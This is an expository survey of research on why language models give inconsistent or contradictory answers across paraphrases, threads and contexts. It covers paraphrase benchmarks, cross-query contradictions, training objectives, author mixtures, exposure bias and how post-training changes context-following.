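In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, the best-known test of whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For example, a model should complete "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on" with the same television network. They tested the fill-in-the-word models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with no further training.

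For facts with only one right answer, the score is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1%, and the smallest ALBERT scored 49.8%, even though the researchers limited each answer to a list of suitable names, which makes agreement easier. They always took the model's top-ranked answer, so none of the disagreement came from random sampling.

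A model can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact is 100% consistent but right only 23% of the time. BERT-large was right 48.1% of the time with the standard wording, but it was right in every wording for only 29.5% of facts. It was more consistent about facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than about those it never got right (48.1%).

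Agreement also depends on the language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel and found considerably lower consistency outside English.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, kept the question the same and put an irrelevant sentence in front of it. An arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, might follow a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle. For each question they drew 30 answers without an added sentence and 30 with one, then computed

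C3 = 1 − distance(P_original, P_altered)

where P_original is the distribution of answers to the plain question and P_altered is the average distribution over the different added sentences. The distance runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 means that the added text made no difference.

Because the score compares distributions, it largely excludes random variation. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time in both conditions gets a score close to 1, even though its threads often disagree. Averaging can also hide the effects of individual sentences, because one that makes "yes" more likely can cancel out another that makes it less likely.

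Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks and found that stable answers were more often correct. On arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher C3 score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. The corresponding figure was 86% for agreement between repeated samples and 84% for agreement between paraphrases. On high-school statistics questions, the figure for C3 was only 60%, not much better than chance.

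They tested another ten models on the statistics questions alone. Across all 26 models, newer ones tended to be more stable. Some of the disagreement between threads therefore probably occurs because the model doesn't know the answer, as BERT-large's results also suggest.

### Answers that cannot all be true

A model can answer every question the same way each time and still contradict itself. Suppose that three fresh threads produce these answers:

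- Reno is farther west than Los Angeles.
- Reno is in Nevada.
- All of Nevada is east of Los Angeles.

Each is plausible. The first is a familiar piece of geography trivia, the second is in any atlas, and the third fits the usual picture of California as the state to the west of Nevada. Any two of them could be true together, but all three could not. (The third is false.)

If the model gives each of these answers with probability 0.9, all three appear together in 0.9³, or 73%, of trials. If it always gives its most probable answer, all three appear in every trial. Removing the randomness keeps the answer to each question the same across trials, but it also makes the contradiction among the three answers certain.

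Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such contradictions in comparisons. They asked 12 post-trained models which of two items came first in time, or which of two US cities or states lay farther east or north. They drew an arrow for each answer. If the arrows form a loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, no order fits them all. Their score is the number of arrows that conflict with the best order they could find, divided by the number of pairs.

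If answers are right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the answers about three items will form a loop in 9% of cases. Larger sets give more chances for loops. On a set of 20 items from ancient history, GPT-4o scored 13.7%, meaning 26 of the 190 pairs had arrows pointing the wrong way. It had no conflicts on US cities. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% on the ancient history set and about 1% or less on the map questions.

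Small models did much worse. Llama 3 8B scored 88% on whether one US state was east of another and 24% on whether it was north. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east–west errors to mistakes in comparing negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. But a model that always got this comparison backwards would produce a consistent mirror image of the map, so these models must have made the mistake only some of the time.

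A high inconsistency score can also reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a confused picture of the country. The test covers each pair of states in both orders, so a model that always placed the first-named state farther east would score 100%, and its answers would look the same in the results as real contradictions. Lin and colleagues also report "inconsistency" on family trees and invented maps, but in those tests they supplied enough facts to determine every answer, and the score is the error rate.

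Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested models on questions that depend on a shared text. They wrote 390 case files on matters such as scheduling and access control, with sets of about five related questions. For each question, the model decides whether the case file implies a statement, rules it out or leaves it open. In the basic test, the model sees the case file and one question at a time. A logic program then checks whether the answers and the case file can all be true together.

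Five post-trained models answered 74–80% of the questions correctly, but only 46–56% of their sets of answers were consistent. For example, in a scheduling case, a model may answer that two meetings can overlap and that every overlap fits within the room's capacity, even though the two meetings together would exceed it.

The models gave their most probable answer each time, so random sampling did not cause the conflicts. Sampling 20 answers to each question and taking the most common one raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 80% to 86%, but its share of consistent sets rose only from 56% to 63%. A program that recorded the earlier answers, found conflicts and had the model revise the conflicting answers raised that share to 94%. With that record, the threads were no longer fully separate.

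These percentages overstate the disagreement between threads, because a single answer that conflicts with the case file makes the whole set inconsistent, even if it is compatible with all the other answers. Consistent sets can also contain wrong answers. If DeepSeek-R1's errors were independent, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-question sets would be free of errors, well below the 56% that were consistent.

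Probabilities can conflict too. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven post-trained models part of a patient's medical record and measured how probable they considered diabetes. They then revealed the rest of the record and measured it again. They also obtained the models' estimates of how likely the new information would be for a patient with diabetes and for one without. By Bayes' rule, the first probability and these two estimates determine what the second probability should be:

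P(diabetes | new information) = (a × p) / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the first probability of diabetes, and *a* and *b* are the likelihoods of the new information with and without the disease. If *p* is 0.3, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the answer should be 0.63. The models' answers typically missed the calculated figure by 24 to 50 percentage points. Each of a model's four numbers might look reasonable by itself, just as each statement about Reno does.

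### How much of this applies to pre-trained models

The tests of joint consistency, twenty questions and shifting opinions all used post-trained models. The original ParaRel tests used pre-trained models, but not the kind that generates text. The closest evidence comes from *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023), which tested the original LLaMA models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel. These models were trained only to predict the next token. A typical inconsistency would be completing "Anne Redpath passed away in" with "Edinburgh" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London".

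The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, gave matching answers to 67% of pairs of wordings, and the largest, with 65 billion, to 71%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some mismatches are not contradictions. A person can be born in both Glasgow and Scotland, but the test counts these as different answers. Some of the automatically generated sentences were unnatural, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", which also reduced agreement.

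Hagström and colleagues found a much larger effect from giving a model relevant text. Atlas, a small model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, scored 74% with the passages and 60% without them. Different wordings of a question tend to retrieve similar passages, so their contexts share more than the question itself.

None of these studies of pre-trained models checks whether a model's answers to different questions can all be true together. A test could give the model unfinished sentences, such as "Of Reno and Los Angeles, the city farther west is", and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two names, so the model would not need to follow instructions.

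*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), the one direct comparison between pre-trained and post-trained versions, unexpectedly found that the pre-trained models were generally more consistent. The post-trained Llama 3 was very consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia, as were the human participants, but the pre-trained version showed no such pattern. High consistency may mean only that a model gives much the same answer whatever the question, like the program that always picks ParaRel's most common answer. Even so, post-training may cause some of the disagreement that users see between conversations.

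## Why pre-training rewards local coherence more than distant agreement

Pre-training does little to reward agreement between distant or separate statements. Some of the possible causes follow mathematically from how pre-training scores a model, while the evidence for others comes from experiments with small models. How much each cause matters for a large model trained on real text is still mostly conjecture.

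### Equal weight for every length of context

Pre-training cuts the corpus into sequences, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it in the same sequence. If a sequence has M + 1 tokens, the model makes its first prediction from one token of context and its last from M. Whitammer and colleagues point out that this amounts to training on M different tasks at once. When the cuts fall at random places, every token is equally likely to land in every position. The average loss after *k* tokens of context is then L(k), the same curve that researchers plot to see how far back context helps. Training therefore reduces

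[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(M)] / M

Pre-training gives equal weight to predicting the next word from three words of context and predicting it from three pages. When the model writes, it always uses the whole text so far, so near the end of a long story, only its ability to predict from long contexts matters.

The formula is derived, but the claim that equal weights harm long-range coherence is only a conjecture. A model with unlimited capacity and training could do all M tasks as well as possible, because it can tell how much context it has. The tasks compete only when capacity or training is limited. Whitammer and colleagues expect long-range prediction to suffer most then, because short-context predictions are easier to learn and few sequences contain a token that depends on distant text. Models learn long-range structure slowly during training, which fits this expectation.

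The rarity of tokens that depend on distant text probably matters more than the equal weight the loss gives every token. With a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, as in GPT-3, only 49 of the 2,048 terms in the loss for a full sequence (2.4%) have 2,000 or more tokens of context. With a maximum of 100,000, the share is 98%, so longer training sequences largely remove that imbalance. But a long sequence may consist of many short documents, which don't help to predict each other, and even in a novel, few words depend on a particular detail from three pages earlier.

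In the earlier example, knowing Mary's diet saved an average of only 0.0075 bits per token. If predicting local phrasing better saves 0.1 bits on half of all tokens, the average saving is 0.05 bits per token, nearly seven times as much. A model with room to learn only one of the two would reach a lower loss by learning the phrasing.

Whitammer and colleagues prove that giving slightly more weight to the longest context would lower the loss on that task, or at least not raise it. The proof gives only the direction of the change, not its size. They also work out when a small amount of coherence boosting should improve predictions:

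L(k) − L(M) > average of KL(P_full ‖ P_short)

The left side is how many bits the full context saves on real text, compared with using only the last *k* tokens. The right side, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is how many bits it would save if real text followed the model's full-context probabilities exactly. Boosting therefore helps when distant text is more informative than the model's predictions imply.

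One small experiment suggests that the problem is partly how much weight the model gives to older context. Whitammer and colleagues had GPT-2 Large generate short sequences, then trained it to bring its ordinary predictions on them closer to its boosted ones. This took 32 training steps, each on 32 sequences of 32 tokens. The share of long-dependent tokens in its writing had been about a tenth below the human level, and it rose to 4.16%, just above that level. The model saw no new human text, so it must already have been able to use the older context. However, the share of its texts that ended in repetition also rose slightly, from 0.46% to 0.64%.

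### No term compares two documents

Within a document, an early statement is part of the context for later ones, so a model that uses it can predict them better. This benefit does not extend across separate documents, because the pre-training loss adds up a score for each document, and the model's predictions for one document do not affect its score on any other.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a general feature of how developers train language models. A pointwise objective scores each output by itself. With *x* for the input and *y* for the output, it has the form

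maximise Σ log P(y | x)

In pre-training, *x* is the context and *y* the next token. Reinforcement learning usually has the same structure, with a reward for each answer in place of the log probability. A relational objective instead scores answers to different inputs together:

maximise the average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Here the function φ could be 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The same idea works for any number of answers, which matters because some statements conflict only when taken together.

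Pres and colleagues give the example of teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. A pointwise score for the first sentence doesn't depend on how the model treats the second. Learning the first may still change how the model treats the second, because the same weights produce both predictions.

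The formula has no relational term, but Pres and colleagues concede that global consistency may still emerge from pointwise training at scale, provided that the process that generated the text is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the training data cover enough cases. For example, a model that learned only true facts would agree with itself in every thread, even if training never scored agreement.

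They reply that developers have already used most of the easily available text, yet models are still inconsistent. This is a reasonable argument against waiting for better coverage, but a weaker one about what causes the inconsistency. A model can also be inconsistent because it hasn't learned the facts, and adding a relational term wouldn't teach it those facts.

A relational term used alone would also have trivial solutions. For example, a model that answers every question vaguely never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore propose combining the term with the ordinary loss, and they acknowledge that such constraints could make a model too rigid on tasks where context should change the answer. They also note that earlier attempts to build known structure into models often helped little compared with scale, although those attempts mostly constrained the model's architecture rather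 than its outputs.

### Many authors, one model

Even a perfect predictor would disagree with itself between threads if the authors of its training text disagreed. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) expresses the probability of a text as a mixture over the authors who might have written it:

P(text) = Σ P(w) × P(text | w)

where *w* is a possible state of belief, P(w) is how common it is among authors, and the sum covers all such states.

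Suppose that 70% of authors answer "yes" to some question, 30% answer "no", and no author ever changes their mind. At the start of a thread, a perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Once it has written "yes", only the first group of authors could have produced the text, so it answers "yes" every later time the question comes up in that thread. In a new thread it starts again from 0.7, so two fresh threads disagree 42% of the time, as in the earlier example.

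In the same example, if a model stops using its first answer three pages later, and nothing else in the text indicates which kind of author is writing, its second answer is a new draw from the 70/30 mixture. The two answers then contradict each other 42% of the time, just as they would in separate conversations. If the model stops using its first answer in only half of cases, the figure is 21%.

Suppose that training minimised the code length of the answer, in nats, plus a relational term equal to the probability that two threads disagree. The best probability of "yes" would then be about 0.87 instead of 0.7, and disagreement between threads would fall from 42% to 23%. But the model would predict the corpus less well, needing about 0.14 more bits per answer, because 30% of authors still answer "no". The disagreement between threads is therefore part of the correct solution for a model whose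 only task is to predict text.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where the two conflicted. Each article came from one author and had no label identifying the author's group. Andreas trained an LSTM to predict the text of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements.

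Of the trained model's articles, 31% matched the first kind of author and 33% the second. The other 36% mixed the two sets, as the third kind of author did. A probe on the model's activations at the fifth token of an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average activations for the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that kind. The model had evidently learned to infer the kind of author and continue accordingly, but its articles contradicted each other, and it also imitated authors who contradicted themselves.

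Real text makes this much harder. An author has many beliefs, and the clues to them are scattered. In Andreas's example from a post-trained version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them when they were a child. No consistent author would write this, and the conflict spans only a few sentences. The mixture of authors therefore explains disagreement between threads better than it explains contradictions within one.

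### Majorities that contradict themselves

The 70/30 example concerns a single question. With several related questions, a model can contradict itself even if it always gives the majority's answer. Take three invented restaurant reviewers:

| | The food is good | The service is good | Both are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carl | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

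Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority says the food is good, a majority says the service is good, and a majority says they are not both good. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise only with three or more statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were left out.

A model trained on equal amounts of text from the three writers should give "yes" probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If it gives each answer in a fresh thread and always picks the most probable one, it contradicts itself every time. If it samples its answers instead, the chance that they conflict is 13/27, or about 48%. In a single thread it can avoid the conflict, because once it has praised both the food and the service, only Ann could be the author.

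Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, propose that pre-training combines authors' judgments in this way, sentence by sentence. To test this, they simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, like a ranking of tennis players by height, and wrote texts in an artificial language comparing pairs of these items. For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a T5 transformer from scratch on 100,000 texts, both to fill in hidden words and to continue a text.

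They then hid the relation between two names and compared each model's probability for "taller" with the share of authors who held that view, counting an author who expressed no view as half a vote. The probability typically differed from the share by 0.10 to 0.15 where more than two-thirds of the authors had a view they could express, and by 0.34 to 0.44 where none did. The share is exactly 0.5 when no author has a view, so the models were confident about comparisons that no author had made.

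Some models violated transitivity in up to one in five of the sets of three comparisons tested, for instance by making it fairly probable that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. Models tended to have more violations when the authors' votes had more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistencies to how they aggregate judgments, for lack of another explanation. However, this correlation means that the votes account for only about 29% of the variation between models. Ordinary prediction errors could account for much of the rest.

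Their definition of a violation is also strict. It counts a set of three conflicting statements as a violation if the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. The restaurant example qualifies because "the food is good", "the service is good" and "they are not both good" each have a probability of 2/3. Yet these probabilities are valid, since each is the proportion of three self-consistent reviewers who agree with the statement. The contradiction appears only when the model has to turn each probability into a "yes" or "no".

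Betz and Richardson also tried to reduce violations by training each model on its own output. They prompted the model with statements to which it assigned high probability, then trained it for 600 steps on its most probable continuations. Violations fell from about 15% to under 4% in models first trained on texts by 15 authors who ranked items very differently and compared only items fairly close together. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

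This is probably because the training texts contained many short arguments, such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C." The models had learned to write such arguments, and sometimes reached a conclusion to which they had assigned a low probability when prompted directly. Training on that conclusion then made it more probable in every thread. The remedy puts related statements in one text, where ordinary prediction training rewards agreement between them.

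It is unclear how far this carries over to natural language. Betz and Richardson found that XLM-RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-word model, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. They leave open whether aggregation causes such errors in real models. Few authors are likely to disagree about where Warsaw is, so this error more likely arose because the model never learned the geography.

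### Whether training filters out errors

These accounts assume that a model learns to reproduce each side of a disagreement about as often as it appears in the training data. Training might instead favour correct answers. A model can learn a single rule that gives every correct answer to a type of arithmetic problem, but it would have to memorise careless mistakes one by one because they follow no rule.

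Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the share of probability on the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, an average of about 12 per problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

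The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable, but the model still scored only 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. So training modestly favoured correct answers over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule.

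Measuring how strongly a model favors the correct solution requires summing the probabilities of all the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong ones 5%. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, but the model is still wrong half the time. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the particular error in the training text, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a higher probability in 87.4% of cases, a figure that greatly exaggerates how strongly the model favors correct solutions.

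An earlier version of the paper argued that models filter out errors because a system of errors that takes more information to describe is harder to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. Going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%. But the share of probability on the correct solution barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, a false rule with up to 64 stored constants was no easier to reject than a simpler one.

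Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In a further experiment, one visible digit of the problem determined which of ten wrong offsets the solution contained. Models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 43–45% of the probability, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. The correct solution was still more probable than the specific wrong one in the training text, and Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less sure of the correct one.

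There are other reasons for caution. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct answers in the main experiment, partly because they gave a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred in training. For one false rule of a different kind, which altered only the first multiplication, models slightly preferred the correct solution, choosing it 55.6% of the time. But the result for consistent falsehoods also held in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs.

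A 59% preference for correct answers would do little to make separate threads agree. If two threads each independently drew the correct answer 59% of the time, one would be right and the other wrong 48% of the time, compared with 50% with no preference. Many disagreements in real text are also between organised positions, such as rival schools of economics, which are closer to Krestnikov's consistent rule than to random errors. The experiments suggest that models learn both sides during pre-training, though the evidence is only from small models and mostly from mathematics.

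### Continuing from mistakes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a well-fitted pre-trained model should still produce certain kinds of errors even if its training documents were all correct and so never contradicted each other. A program that only repeated its training documents would avoid these errors, but it would fail at the basic task of estimating how probable other texts are.

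When a model generates text, an error becomes part of the context and can lead to further errors, because the model learned to continue human text rather than its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrow a result from research on machines that learn by imitating an expert. If a model makes an average error of ε per token when predicting human text, its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between two limits:

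T × ε ≤ total error ≤ T² × ε

At the lower limit, mistakes do not affect later predictions, while at the upper limit a single mistake can ruin everything after it. Both limits come from a derivation, and only an experiment can show where a real model falls between them.

Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages up to a total of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution of text. They report that errors accumulate almost quadratically with length. The total error was 39% above the lower limit with ordinary sampling, and 61% above it when the model always chose the most probable token.

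Those percentages put the model's error far below the quadratic upper limit. At 512 tokens, that limit is 512 times the lower one, whereas the error was only about 1.4 to 1.6 times the lower one. The stand-in, which also learned only from human text, is least reliable in strange contexts, where its accuracy matters most. Still, the excess error grew with length, as did the uncertainty that Cao and colleagues measured in pre-trained models' own writing.

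He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found much less of a problem. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on Wikipedia and had them continue passages written either by humans or by the models themselves. If mistakes compounded, the models should do increasingly worse on their own text as the passages got longer. Automatic measures of quality differed by around 1% or less between the two kinds of passage. People rated how well the transformer's continuations fitted the earlier text about 3% lower when the model had written that text, and this difference did not grow as the passages increased from 20 to 60 tokens.

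He et al. found that the models could recover from an opening passage whose words had been shuffled. The next few words were worse, but the quality improved as the model kept writing.

Sixty tokens is only a few sentences, so the experiment can't rule out that mistakes accumulate slowly. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored its context altogether would pass their test easily, because its earlier mistakes could not affect it. A model may therefore recover from damaged text partly because it makes little use of older text, and it may lose track of facts such as Mary's diet for the same reason.

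According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), if some setting of a model's weights reproduces the true distribution of text exactly, there is a guarantee on the quality of generated text that does not weaken with length. If no setting does, quality can decline as the text gets longer. Real language models are almost certainly in the second situation, but this theoretical result doesn't establish how fast a particular model will decline.

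### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest measurements of compounding come from post-trained models on a simple task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total. On each turn, the user named one word and the model had to add that word's number to the total.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, never corrects itself and makes its errors independently, it has a 50% chance of completing

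H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The best of the models they tested in this way, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause this, yet the model was nearly perfect on the first turn. Its accuracy must have declined along the way.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation alone barely reduced their accuracy. The models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less susceptible to it.

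They suggest that a model makes more errors after earlier mistakes because pre-training taught it to predict likely continuations, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Andreas's model stayed consistent within an article through the same process, by working out which set of beliefs the author held and keeping to it. In this case, the earlier turns suggest an author who is bad at arithmetic, so the model can make more errors by matching them.

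The explanation is still a conjecture. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely ones. It could also be because these models' earlier reasoning is not in their context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced the effect in models that do not reason first.

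A running total leaves unusually little room for error because it has only one correct value at each step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a limit in which earlier errors reduce reliability only once the text has committed to a meaning from which the intended one can no longer be reached. Most slips in a story do not rule out the intended meaning. If Mary orders a cheeseburger, a later sentence can explain that she gave up her diet last week. A story in which she dies on page two but must be alive on page five is harder to repair.

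What the model has to carry forward also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a simple counter that the model wrote out, read back and increased by one at every step. The counter stayed reliable at run lengths where Sinha and colleagues' running total failed, probably because each step was so much easier. But inserting blocks of other text into the context degraded the counter far more than the model's processing of each separate item.

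## What scale and further training change

If pre-training is the source of the limit, a post-trained model should be more consistent than the pre-trained model it was built from. The two have the same architecture, number of parameters and original training text, so only the later training differs. But a pre-trained model may continue a question instead of answering it, so part of any gap can come from the pre-trained model not doing the task.

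Examples in the prompt reduce this problem. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models adapt their advice to the situation, for instance by no longer suggesting a painkiller once the user has taken one. With examples in the prompt, some of the larger pre-trained models did about as well as their post-trained versions.

### Requests for 8,192 words

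In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked four pre-trained models for texts of exactly 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. The 360 tasks included stories, summaries and answers to open questions. All four stopped far too early. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1,090 words, Mistral 7B 1,077, Qwen2.5 7B 913 and GLM-4 9B 567. They all did worse than their post-trained counterparts, although the post-trained Mistral came from a later release.

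Zhang and colleagues conclude that models stop early mainly because of their pre-training, and suggest that the training text contains too few long documents. But a model can stop early without losing coherence. A pre-trained model stops where it predicts that the document ends, and many documents end within 1,000 words. A short text also has less room for contradictions, so a model that fails this test could still rarely contradict itself.

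The pre-trained models also refused outright in 1.5–4% of cases. A model trained only to predict text is unlikely to refuse unless that text contains examples of assistants refusing, so the pre-training text probably included some conversations with assistants. If so, recent pre-trained models have already learned a little of what post-training teaches, which makes the comparison less clean than it was for GPT-2.

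Four post-trained models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, came much closer to a requested length when they worked from a plan. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines resembling a book's table of contents, which the models refined before writing. On 8,192-word creative texts, the models' scores for matching the requested length rose from 2–12 to 67–76 out of 100. The models could evidently write at length, but seldom did so without a plan.

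### Misleading sentences in the context

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how much earlier text lowers a model's accuracy. Models answered factual questions, such as which country Tokyo is in, each preceded by one sentence. That sentence was true but irrelevant ("Paris is part of France"), false ("Tokyo is part of France"), or the model's own earlier answer to the same question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the average drop across the three kinds of sentence.

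| Model | Question alone | Irrelevant sentence | False sentence | Own earlier answer | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pre-trained | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 75.4 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B, pre-trained | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 69.0 | 13.5 |
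| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 | 82.8 | 4.5 |

The Llama pair is the best evidence, because its two versions were equally accurate on the question alone. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered the pre-trained version's accuracy by 35 points and the post-trained version's by 6. The Gemma result is harder to interpret because the pre-trained version did worse after an irrelevant sentence than after a false one, which is odd if only the content of the sentence mattered. That version may have been continuing the prompt's pattern instead of answering the question.

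Post-training did not help in every case. The post-trained Gemma lost 28 points when its own earlier answer came before the question, while the pre-trained version lost nothing.

Post-training also did little to weaken the models' tendency to repeat. Liu and Chu measured how much more probable a sentence becomes as the model's reply when it has already appeared in the prompt. For the pre-trained Llama, the average log probability per token rose by 2.11, which makes each token about eight times as probable on average. For the post-trained version, it rose by 2.14. The increase was 2.42 before post-training and 2.32 after it for Gemma, and 1.67 before and 1.48 after for Mistral. Post-trained models may resist the misleading sentence only because the correct answer starts with a larger lead in probability.

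Much of this pull comes from a few attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention mechanism. Switching off 2–4% of a model's heads roughly halved the effect and lowered accuracy by about two points on average when no sentence was added.

### Why following the context helps within a thread and hurts between threads

If a model is given the sentence "Tokyo is part of France" and then places Tokyo in France, its answer is wrong but consistent with the thread. In another thread without that sentence, it will probably answer "Japan". Following the context therefore keeps the model's answers consistent within a thread but makes them conflict across threads.

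Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question with probability 0.9 when nothing in the context bears on it. Let λ be the weight it gives to the answer that the context favours:

P(yes) = (1 − λ) × 0.9 + λ × c

where c is 1 if the earlier text favours "yes" and 0 if it favours "no". Now ask the question twice in one thread, so that the first answer is context for the second. If λ is 0, the two answers differ 18% of the time. If λ is 0.5, they differ only 9% of the time.

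The question can also be asked once in each of two threads, one beginning with text that favours "yes" and the other with text that favours "no". With λ at 0, the answers again differ 18% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.95 and 0.45, and the answers differ 54.5% of the time. Giving the context more weight thus halves the disagreement within a thread but triples it between threads. To reduce both, a model would have to give its own earlier statements more weight than it gives the rest of the context.

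Liu and Chu's second experiment shows both effects. They asked the same six models for opinions on 130 topics from the World Values Survey, such as the importance of family, and compared each model's answers with and without an added sentence. They split the results by whether the original answer was favourable or unfavourable, which gives six comparisons between pre-trained and post-trained versions.

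When the added sentence was the model's own earlier answer, the pre-trained version kept its opinion more often in five of the six comparisons. For favourable opinions, the pre-trained models kept 99% and the post-trained models 82–94%. But when the sentence expressed the opposite leaning on a different topic, the post-trained version kept its opinion more often in five of the six. For example, after a favourable sentence, Mistral's pre-trained version kept 47% of its unfavourable opinions and its post-trained version kept 66%. Liu and Chu classified the opinions automatically, by how similar each answer was to a statement for and a statement against, so small differences mean little.

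Pre-trained models usually, but not always, follow the context more than models with further training do. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, including plain assertion, a command to remember it and a report of what someone's brother believes. For example, after stating that London is the capital of France, they asked the model whether London is the capital and, separately, whether Paris is. They counted a model as following the statement only if it answered "yes" about London and "no" about Paris.

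In most pairs, the pre-trained version followed the false statements as much as the post-trained version or more. For Qwen3-8B, however, the post-trained version agreed with them 18.1% more. For the smallest Llama model, which version followed them more depended on how the statement expressed certainty or cited its source. The comparison doesn't hold the facts fixed, because Du and colleagues tested each model only on facts it got right without the false statement. A post-trained model that answers more questions correctly is therefore tested on a different set of facts, which may include more that it barely knows.

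The models' answers also depended on wording. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" influenced the answers more than average, and reports of someone else's belief influenced them less. Both contain the same key words, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

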